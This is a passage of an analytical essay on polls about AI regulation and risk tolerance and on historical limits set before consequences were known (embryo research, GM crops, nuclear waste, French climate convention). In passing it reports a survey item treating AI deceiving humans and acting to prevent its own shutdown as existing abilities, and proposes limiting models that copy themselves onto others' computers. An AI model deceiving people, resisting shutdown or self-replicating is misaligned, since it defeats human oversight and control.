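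Many others seem to have had no view yet. Asked whether creating AI is "a matter of right and wrong", 37% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 31% were neutral on whether it would be irresponsible not to create it. On average, respondents would give 57% of future public debate about AI policy to science and 42% to the public's values, so they evidently thought neither was enough alone.

### Standards, bans and no regulation

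A third test is to attach an alternative or a cost to a policy and see who still supports it. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters questioned 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, using online panels that people had chosen to join. The institute calls its research independent, but it also presents the results as a majority for binding oversight. Its main questions made voters choose between two policies:

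| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

The ban would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. It won the support of 63% of voters when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% when standards were an option. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first case and reject it in the second without changing her mind. The same ordering explains the answers on local data centres. Support for banning them was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements. These results are evidence that many voters rank the options consistently.

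Agree-or-disagree questions are less reliable. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Voters could agree with both proposals without giving anything up. They might change their minds about the off switch if it also let a government shut down the AI that runs a hospital.

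The institute says that most of its policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. According to its report, sceptics of regulation fear losing new drugs and falling behind China. But as the report describes the main question, the standards would stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, while no regulation would hold users responsible for anything illegal. Neither description quantifies what voters would lose, so the 78% shows a preference for rules over no rules, but not how strict voters want the rules to be.

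The institute also reports that support for federal oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight framings. This suggests that most respondents favor oversight, but it is weaker evidence that wording has little effect, because the eight questions covered different proposals. Support was lowest for national-security testing and highest for mandatory standards, and some of that difference may reflect the policies themselves.

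### Support for several policies at once

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from technology and accuses many AI companies of obstructing safety rules. Before asking about superhuman AI, the pollsters described it as a system that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They gave examples, such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI, and said that proponents expect "enormous benefits" while critics warn of "extreme risks". The pollsters gave respondents more information than most polls do, but did not tell them how likely either outcome is.

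According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of U.S. respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

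Respondents rated each approach to regulation separately, and many supported approaches that conflict. About 73% wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Regulation "like software" was nearly as popular, ahead of an immediate pause at 64%, so a legislator could cite the survey for either kind of regulation. At least a third of respondents must have supported both, although companies usually sell software without any government testing. These people may want some rules but have no firm view about which.

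The pollsters also tested respondents' knowledge by asking which of 16 things AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Informing people may make them more cautious, but the quiz also favored people who had followed the warnings about AI, because it counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who called themselves experts, used AI daily or worked in technology were more open to unrestricted development, as were low scorers. The relationship between knowledge and caution therefore depends on how pollsters measure knowledge.

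The sponsors of these surveys could have influenced the results through their choice of questions. But pollsters without an obvious stake have found broadly similar results. A Quinnipiac University poll from April 2025, which the Future of Life Institute cites, found that 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

### The aviation standard

People can say how much risk they would accept from AI without learning any engineering if they can compare it with another industry. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, describes a survey he worked on of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. He compares this standard with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier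 than flying, or 30,000 times on AI experts' own estimates. He wants mandatory safety testing and independent audits, and rejects the Australian Productivity Commission's view that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort.

For aviation, he uses a risk of death of 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, which implies 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year. For AI, he cites forecasters who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. A risk 4,000 times that of aviation implies 600,000 AI deaths in an average year, or 45 million over the 75 years to 2100.

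Noetel's article does not show how a 2% chance becomes 45 million deaths, but a likely calculation can be reconstructed. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that an earlier forecasting tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. A 2% chance of that gives an average of only 16 million deaths. If a fifth of the 2% is the chance that all 8 billion people die, the average rises to about 45 million. A similar calculation accounts for the higher ratio. The tournament's forecasters gave roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, and if that is part of the 12%, the result is about 28,000 times the aviation figure.

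The ratio varies widely with the forecast. Saeri and colleagues also report tournament estimates for 2030, which range from 0.01% to 0.35%. The table spreads these estimates over five years and the others over 75.

| Forecast | Average deaths a year | Compared with 150 aviation deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths by 2030 | 16,000 | about 110 times |
| 0.35% chance of the same by 2030 | 560,000 | 3,700 times |
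| 2% chance of the same by 2100 | 213,000 | 1,400 times |
| 2% by 2100, a fifth of it extinction | 597,000 | 4,000 times |
| 12% by 2100, a quarter of it extinction | 4.2 million | 28,000 times |

The Australians' answer is the same in every row. The gap would still be 4,000 if only 30% of them had chosen the aviation standard, because the percentage who chose it doesn't enter the calculation. The survey measures how many people hold the standard, and experts supply everything that determines the size of the gap.

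The aviation figure is uncertain too, though less so. David Learmount, who has compiled an annual review of airline safety for 45 years, counts 420 deaths in 2025 in *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance*. Using that baseline, the 4,000-fold gap shrinks to about 1,400-fold, and using the 2,230 deaths of 1985, the worst year he records, it shrinks to about 270-fold. Respondents probably had none of these numbers in mind and meant only that AI should be about as safe as flying.

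Noetel's broader conclusion still holds after these changes. For AI to match 150 deaths a year until 2100, the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people would have to be below about 1 in 71,000. All the forecasts he cites are far higher. Each therefore implies a gap, although the figure of 4,000 is not a measurement.

#### What respondents would give up

Noetel's account of the aviation question does not mention any trade-off. People who fly accept a small risk for a benefit they know well, and they pay for safety in the ticket price. A respondent who wants the same safety standard for AI has not said whether she would give up a new cancer treatment to get it.

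Other questions in the survey did specify a trade-off. Eighty per cent of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept even fifty years. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. By the threshold formula, anyone who refuses that offer considers the catastrophe at least 99 times as bad as those benefits are good. Companies' safety frameworks lack this kind of number, and people without technical knowledge were able to give it once they were told the risk and the benefit.

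Their answers also show how much the benefit matters. If a catastrophe means 800 million deaths, a 1% risk by 2100 is about 700 times the aviation standard. Since 94% had asked for that standard and only half refused the 1% risk, at least 44% of respondents asked for aviation-level safety in one question but did not refuse a far greater risk in another. These answers can be consistent, because people can reasonably accept more risk for a longer life. But a government that treated the 94% as the public's risk tolerance would enforce a limit that many of those people might relax for a large enough benefit.

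The delay question has a different weakness. It told people what the delay would achieve, but nobody knows whether ten more years would reduce the risk tenfold or hardly at all. The answers are good evidence that Australians would wait for a large and certain improvement in safety, but little evidence of how long they would wait for an uncertain one.

Noetel's comparison also relies on a value judgment that respondents never made. Averaging treats 150 deaths every year as equivalent to a very small chance that everyone dies. Many people would consider extinction much worse than the same average number of deaths spread over time, since it would also prevent all future lives. Others care most about the risk to themselves and their families. Researchers would have to ask respondents directly to learn which comparison they had in mind.

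### How well experts foresee

If experts could reliably predict the consequences of AI, citizens would only have to compare the forecasts with their own limits. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries for such forecasts. Noetel was one of the lead researchers, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts in the relevant area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

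On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments added no new safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With what the researchers called pragmatic mitigations, that estimate fell to 12%, and none of the 24 estimates fell below 5%.

These percentages are far higher than those from forecasting tournaments, partly because "catastrophic" covers much more. The term applied to more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a global democratic collapse. Taken literally, the thresholds equate one death with $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.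 Two experts who expected the same events could therefore give different probabilities if they disagreed about which were catastrophic.

The selection of experts may also have raised the figures. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than did superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The researchers chose specialists because superforecasters may not understand 24 technical risks well enough to tell them apart.

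Events up to 2030 will only weakly test the experts' estimates. If the 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 15%, and five years without a catastrophe would make the estimates look badly wrong. But that outcome would be much more likely if a single cause, such as a reckless race between companies, tended to produce several catastrophes together. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined chance and think the outcomes are probably correlated.

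Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check, and experts have erred in the other direction on them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly asks a panel of experts to predict AI progress, obtained a median forecast of 14% for a hard coding benchmark in 2026. AI systems have since reached 33%. The institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Experts may therefore be underestimating AI's abilities while overestimating the chance of disaster, or underestimating both. Benchmark scores aren't enough to tell which, because the danger also depends on who uses a model and how well others defend themselves.

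### Where researchers and the public disagree

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking experts for probabilities because single figures hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. They analysed survey answers from 4,260 researchers, collected in June and July 2024, and compared some of the answers with 2023 surveys of the British public. Only about 5% of the researchers they contacted completed the survey, and most respondents worked at universities, so the staff who build the largest models made up little of the sample.

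Researchers were much more positive about AI than the public was. Among researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. While 36% of the public saw no way AI could improve people's lives, less than 1% of researchers agreed. The two groups had similar views on harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest.

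When researchers named their greatest worry about AI, only about 3% gave existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a correction to the attention that such risks receive. That slightly overstates the finding, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about criminal misuse of AI, which she considers certain. Some of the 11% who named malicious use may also have been thinking of biological weapons. The answers show what is on researchers' minds, but researchers with very different forecasts could have given the same answers.

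The gap over benefits could come from facts, values or personal interest. Researchers know more about what AI can do, but they also enjoy working on it and earn a living from it, and they may never have to deal with an automated benefits office. A pollster could separate these explanations by giving both groups the same forecast and asking what they would accept, as in the Australian question about a 1% risk of catastrophe. If researchers and the public gave the same answers, their disagreement over AI would be mainly factual. If researchers still accepted more risk, the disagreement would be at least partly about values, and their technical knowledge would not obviously entitle them to prevail.

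Some apparent disagreements between the public and researchers arise because more of the public answer "don't know". For example, 37% of the British public thought that AI companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train on text or images, compared with 47% of researchers at universities and 43% of those in industry. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who had an opinion, about 49% of the public and between 45% and 49% of the researchers wanted explicit permission.

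The disagreement over explainability is more likely to be about values. When surveys asked people to choose between more accurate AI decisions and more explainable ones, researchers cared less about explanations than the public did. This may be because researchers know that explanations of complex models are often unreliable, which would be a factual reason. But someone refused a loan by a computer might want an explanation even if it made the system slightly less accurate, and that preference is not a factual error that researchers could correct.

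Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction between disagreements within their expert panel. Experts disagreed about who is vulnerable to each risk, and better evidence could largely resolve that disagreement. They also disagreed about who is responsible for preventing each risk, for example whether the companies that supply computing power should answer for harm that AI agents cause together. More data would not settle that question, because it depends on how far responsibility extends along a chain of causes.

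### What expert mistakes imply for citizens

Experts can be wrong and still know more than other people. On the coding benchmark, the panel's median forecast missed by 19 percentage points, while a random guess between 0 and 100 would have missed by about 28 points on average. To find out whether ordinary citizens would have done better, the institute would have to ask them the same question before anybody knew the answer.

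The public may occasionally be right where experts are wrong. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 49% of adults expected AI to match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks within two years. If it does, those adults will have forecast more accurately than many cautious specialists. That would be a poor reason to rely on their next forecast, though, unless they reached the first by a method that also works for other questions.

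Expert error weakens the claim that experts should choose how much risk to accept because they can foresee the consequences. An engineer who can explain how a model finds security flaws may have little idea how society will look five years after its release. Citizens should generally believe her explanation of the model. Her forecast about society deserves some weight, but she has less reason to expect citizens to let it decide how much risk to accept.

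It also affects what organisers should tell citizens. Telling them only that "experts expect 14%" would have been accurate in one sense but badly misleading. Organisers could instead show the spread of the forecasts and how earlier ones turned out. A panel that knew experts had recently underestimated progress might reasonably ask for a shorter mandate or a lower threshold for review.

A triggered review would protect citizens against this kind of error. Suppose a panel had accepted the forecast of 14% and asked to meet again when a model reached 30%, expecting that to take years. Although the forecast was wrong, the panel would have met again when a model scored 33%.

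## Earlier technologies whose consequences were unknown when limits were set

A panel that sets limits on advanced AI today may not learn for years whether it chose well. For some older technologies, at least part of the answer is now known. Britain limited embryo research decades before scientists could reach the limit, and it asked its public about genetically modified crops before the main field trial results were out. Canada had to plan for nuclear waste that will outlast any government. France's citizens' convention on climate differs because the government chose the goal and asked citizens how to reach it.

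### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The birth in 1978 of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) showed the public that scientists could create human embryos in a laboratory, though keeping them alive there was still difficult. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* reports that a US government ethics board proposed in 1979 that researchers keep no embryo longer than 14 days, which then seemed more than enough time for any experiment. Britain set up its own inquiry in July 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. According to Hansard (1984), its terms of reference covered "recent and potential developments", so it had to judge things that nobody could yet do. The inquiry's report, published by the Department of Health & Social Security as *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), proposed a 14-day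 limit, which became law in 1990.

Warnock's committee included scientists, physicians, legal experts, a social worker and a theologian, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*, so it was not a lay sample. It took evidence from about 300 expert individuals and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that the committee never published this evidence or explained how it had influenced the recommendations. The case therefore shows that people from outside embryology can help to set a limit before the facts are known, but not that a group chosen by lottery would have done as well or that the letters made any difference.

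The committee also denied that it could settle the facts first and the values afterwards. People expected it to say when human life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* quotes its reply that answers to such questions are "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". The committee instead asked up to what stage of development people could justifiably destroy an embryo, which its members could answer while still disagreeing about when a person's life starts.

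The 14-day limit on embryo research had a plausible basis in biology. At about day 15 the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, and from about then the embryo can no longer split into twins. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* says the number was not arbitrary. Warnock conceded that in a sense it was, according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), though she added that the committee had not drawn it out of a hat. These views are compatible, because embryology can show that something important happens around the fifteenth day, but not that it matters more than what happens on the seventh or the twentieth. Warnock also wanted a limit that was easy to enforce, and said that "everyone can count up to 14".

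For about thirty years the 14-day rule hardly restricted scientists, because they couldn't keep human embryos alive in the lab long enough to break it. Then in 2016 two teams, one in the United States and one in Britain, kept embryos alive up to the limit and ended their experiments there. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics now says that researchers destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, and no longer because the technique fails. Many scientists think they could learn about miscarriage and congenital disorders by studying embryos for a few more days.

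This case partly supports both Brennan and his opponents. The committee chose a limit without knowing what benefits would be lost, which Brennan thinks nobody can reasonably do, and the limit still gave researchers and the public a settled rule for decades. But the committee could manage without that knowledge because almost no benefits were being lost at the time. Its judgment doesn't settle whether a better understanding of miscarriage would justify studying embryos for another week, which people now have to decide. The benefits lost are also hard to measure, because relatively little is known about the days after the fourteenth and the rule forbids the research that would reveal them.

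#### Attempts to revise it

The 14-day limit on human embryo research has lasted, but agreement on it has weakened. Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021) reports that the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its 14-day guidance in May 2021 without setting a new limit. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, later recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The regulator had acknowledged the objection that scientists should first learn more from the 14 days they already have.

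On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Until then they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which were too developed to show what happens in the first hours. The new law forbids anyone to implant the embryos, and it keeps the 14-day maximum even though the legislators who backed it wanted more research.

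Britain has begun to ask lay people about extending the 14-day limit on embryo research. In a 2023 dialogue, many participants supported some extension, hoping for better IVF and fewer miscarriages (BioNews' *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research*), although some worried that an extension could lead to genetically altered humans (BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*). The Human Developmental Biology Initiative (HDBI), a research programme whose field would benefit from an extension, helped to pay for the dialogue and reports that participants were amazed at the progress of embryo research. As with Meta's forums, the sponsor's interest is a reason to check the briefing participants received.

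Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) describes a larger exercise, in which more than 100 people, broadly representative of the UK, spent 25 hours over six sessions on the question. Another 135 people, many from groups that medical researchers usually neglect, had already taken part in separate conversations. Since nobody knows what research after day 14 would find, the organisers wrote fictional scenarios set in future homes and workplaces, and participants considered what they would think of the rule in each.

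Scenarios are a sensible way to brief people about shared uncertainty because participants can test a value against several futures without anyone claiming to know which will happen. Their weakness is that the organisers choose the futures. A participant who imagines a couple spared a fourth miscarriage may answer differently from one who imagines a laboratory repeatedly asking to extend the limit by another week. It was still unclear in April whether the summit had changed anyone's mind, and members of the group overseeing it asked if there were any data on this (Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026)). They also advised the organisers to report the views of people who wanted a lower limit or none at all. The Council planned to publish the findings in autumn 2026.

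The committee did not define what counts as an embryo, and that omission may matter more than the number of days. Scientists can now use stem cells to build embryo models, which imitate early development without fertilisation. Britain's 14-day rule doesn't cover these models, and a day limit is easy to apply only if people agree on what it covers and when the count begins. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics warns that the models might one day be able to feel pain, but it argues against simply treating them as embryos, an approach that it says has effectively halted such research in Australia.

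### "GM Nation?"

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Experts were unsure how these crops would affect wildlife and neighbouring fields, and some of the public feared long-term effects on health. The government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", which a steering board ran independently of ministers in June and July.

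Anyone could attend one of several hundred local meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people returned one. More than half of them said they did not want GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. But people chose whether to take part, which can badly distort a result. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people strongly oppose a crop, and that 10% of them fill in the questionnaire compared with 1% of everyone else. The organisers would receive 20 forms from strong opponents and 8 from other people, so strong opponents would make up 71% of respondents but only 20% of the public.

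The steering board knew about this problem, so it also recruited 77 people who had not been active in the debate. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks researching the subject themselves, and then met again. At first they were less hostile to GM than the people who had filled in questionnaires, but their attitudes hardened as they learned more. They accepted that GM might bring some benefits, especially in medicine and for poorer countries, but they grew more worried about most of the risks and more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health. The board concluded that the committed opponents were not so different from everyone else.

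Independent evaluators led by Tom Horlick-Jones were less sure. A national survey of 1,363 people after the debate also found more opponents than supporters of GM food, but many respondents took neither side. The debate therefore probably reflected real unease but exaggerated its strength. The recruited groups don't settle the dispute, because they had only 77 members, the board used no control group, and members who looked for their own information may have found whatever was most alarming. Still, if the briefing made people more aware of experts' uncertainty, it did part of what a briefing should do.

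The debate was poorly timed. It closed days before the government published its own review of the science, and before the results of large field trials came out in October. The trials compared wildlife in fields of conventional crops with wildlife in fields of GM crops that could withstand powerful weedkillers. GM beet and oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the conventional versions, while GM maize was better. But most of the conventional maize had received a weedkiller that the European Union was about to ban, which complicated the maize result.

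In March 2004 the government refused the beet and the oilseed rape and approved the maize with conditions. Bayer, which had developed the maize, then withdrew it as uneconomic. Participants who had wanted more research before a decision could feel that the trials had proved them right. Later evidence has given less support to those who feared for their health. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Policymakers could have taken both findings into account under a mandate to wait for evidence, but not under a mandate of "never, under any circumstances".

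### Canada's nuclear waste

Used nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Engineers can model how rock and containers will behave, but nobody can predict what kind of society will live above them. In 1998 a Canadian federal review panel concluded that the technical case for burying the country's waste deep underground was adequate for that stage of planning, but that the plan had not been shown to have broad public support. A 2002 law then required the companies that produced the waste to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which had to compare three options: burying the fuel, leaving it at the reactors or storing it at one central site.

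The NWMO consulted the public for three years. As part of this, 462 people in twelve cities spent a day discussing what they would want from any solution. They thought the generation that had used the electricity should deal with the waste, but they also wanted later generations to be able to use better knowledge. These aims conflict. Burying the fuel and sealing the shaft would fulfil today's responsibility but make it hard for anyone to change course. Storing the fuel would keep every option open but leave the work to people who had never used the power.

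In 2005 the NWMO proposed a fourth option meant to satisfy both aims, and the government adopted it two years later. The fuel stays at the reactors while the organisation looks for a willing host community. Operators then place the fuel deep underground, monitor it, and keep it retrievable for a long period. A later generation decides when to close the repository permanently. People who knew no geology influenced this design considerably because they had stated two values clearly enough for engineers to work with. Of the four cases, this is probably the closest to Christiano's division of labour.

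Keeping the waste retrievable has drawbacks that the participants could hardly have estimated. An open repository needs guards and maintenance, which future governments would have to provide. A country that fell into war might leave the shaft open. How long to wait before sealing it is therefore another trade-off, and it depends partly on how much people learn from the monitoring.

In November 2024 Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) chose a site in north-western Ontario for a repository for used nuclear fuel, after the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to continue with the process. The repository will probably not open before the 2040s, so nobody can yet say whether the plan is safe. The process has, however, found willing hosts for something few communities want.

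Critics noted at the time that participants in the consultation could discuss what to do with the waste but not whether Canada should keep producing it, although many of them raised the question. The companies that owned the waste also controlled the organisation that ran the consultation. AI developers have likewise consulted people about how a model should behave, but seldom about whether to build the next one.

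### France's climate convention

Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, describes the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019 with 150 people chosen by lottery to reflect the country's diversity. The government asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, while respecting social justice. Politicians therefore set the aim and citizens chose the means, whereas Christiano would have citizens set the aims and experts choose the means. Most of the proposals also concerned familiar things, such as cars, food and heating, rather than new technology. Of the four cases, this one offers the least evidence about whether people can choose values before they know the consequences.

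Members worked in five groups, on transport, food, consumption, work and production, and housing. Legal and technical experts helped them draft laws. They met in seven sessions over several months. The public submitted more than 1,000 suggestions through a website, but members had too little time to consider them properly. Some members felt that the experts were steering the discussion, particularly when expert advice conflicted with what members wanted. Activists also lobbied members near the venue.

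The members produced 149 proposals, which Ter-Minassian takes as a sign that citizens can deal with complex issues. The proposals do show that the members could turn a broad goal into specific measures, but showing that those measures would have met the target would require an estimate of their combined effect. The members also had to make value judgments about whether drivers, airlines or homeowners should bear more of the burden.

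President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without a filter". He rejected a few at once, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and the Climate and Resilience Law of 2021 weakened several others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the threshold at two and a half. Anyone could see how far the government had retreated because the members had specified a number, but the members had no power to do anything about it.

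### How the cases compare

The limits differ in how easily people can undo a mistake, how quickly the facts change and whether outsiders can check compliance.

| Case | Undoing a mistake | Speed of change | Checking the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research | Parliament can lengthen or shorten the limit | About 30 years before laboratories reached it | Easy for embryos: count the days |
| GM crops | Easy to lift a refusal; hard to recall pollen and seed | Several growing seasons for a trial | Easy for a ban; harder for rules on mixing between fields |
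| Nuclear waste | Possible until the site is sealed, at a cost | Decades for each stage | Needs instruments and access to the site |
| French climate measures | Laws are easy to change; past emissions are not | Emissions figures every year | Easy for one measure; hard for the combined effect |

The 14-day limit does well on every criterion, which helps explain why people often recommend it as a model for other technologies. Its timing was also lucky. In 1984 nobody had built a business on older embryos, so the dependence that Collingridge described had not begun. By the time of the GM debate, companies had already developed crops and applied for permission to sell them, and both sides had been arguing for years.

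Canada's plan is weaker on checking, but it is the only one of the four that included review from the start. Britain's law has no review date, so embryologists who want to change it have to persuade Parliament to reopen it. That has probably protected the 14-day limit from constant pressure, but it has also meant that ten years after laboratories grew embryos to day 14, Parliament had still not decided whether they may go further.

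### How far AI resembles them

AI developers could borrow the idea of setting a limit before anyone can reach it. A panel might decide now that no company may run a model able to copy itself onto other people's computers unless a public body has agreed. If no model can do this reliably, the limit restricts little today. Participants would not need to predict when a model will be able to do it. As with the embryo rule, they would be deciding that a company that later wants to cross the limit must make its case in public.

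It is hard to know when an AI model has reached a limit. An embryologist can count the days to the 14-day limit, but an AI developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. In early August 2026, OpenAI could not tell whether Astra had reached its critical level. A limit on capability therefore needs a margin for error. If tests might understate a capability by a factor of two, a cautious developer would have to stop when tests show half the permitted level. If that capability doubles every four months, the developer gives up four months of progress, compared with less than a day for an embryologist who is unsure of the hour of fertilisation.

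AI also has no obvious unit for setting limits that corresponds to days for embryos. Human embryos develop at roughly the same pace, so an inspector can judge fairly well from an embryo's age what stage it has reached. British law adds the primitive streak as a limit in case an embryo develops early. The computing power used to train an AI model is almost as easy to count as days, but a limit on it could fail in the same way as a limit on model size. Embryo models pose a similar problem for the 14-day rule.

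The number of people who must comply matters too. Embryo research in Britain takes place in licensed laboratories with scarce material, and stopping an experiment leaves nothing dangerous behind, whereas thousands of people can copy a published AI model within hours. Competition is also more intense in AI, partly because of its military importance. Few people would expect a country to lose a war because it kept the 14-day limit on embryo research while others relaxed it, though it might lose some scientists and medical discoveries.

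AI is closer to the Canadian nuclear waste case in that the industry holds most of the knowledge and has organised much of the consultation. But Canada had time to decide, because used fuel could stay safely enough at the reactors while the Nuclear Waste Management Organization spent three years asking people what they wanted and, after the government's decision, another seventeen finding a site. A staged plan for AI would work similarly only if developers stayed at each stage until someone had decided about the next, and competition makes it harder for them to wait.

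### Why these four are not typical

Writers on technology policy cite the same few cases, and they remember the 14-day limit partly because it lasted. Suppose governments had set 100 limits on technologies before the consequences were known, and 10 had lasted. If writers remembered 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the 90 that failed, nearly half the remembered limits would be successes, although the true rate was one in ten. Nobody has counted, so the real figures could be better or worse.

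All four cases also come from rich democracies that had the money to consult people and usually published what they did. Where governments consulted nobody, there is often little to study. Nelson, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces American regulators to public dismay at quack medicines, polluted air and road deaths. Such late responses seem more typical than Warnock's committee, and in them the public made its value judgment after seeing the victims.

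Needless caution is harder to find in the historical record than needless harm. Patients harmed by a dangerous drug can testify, but nobody can name the couple who would have had a child if scientists had been free to study a 20-day embryo. A historian who counted only visible damage would therefore tend to conclude that strict limits work. A fairer test would be to list every technology that some parliament considered restricting in a given decade, including those it left alone, and trace what happened to each.
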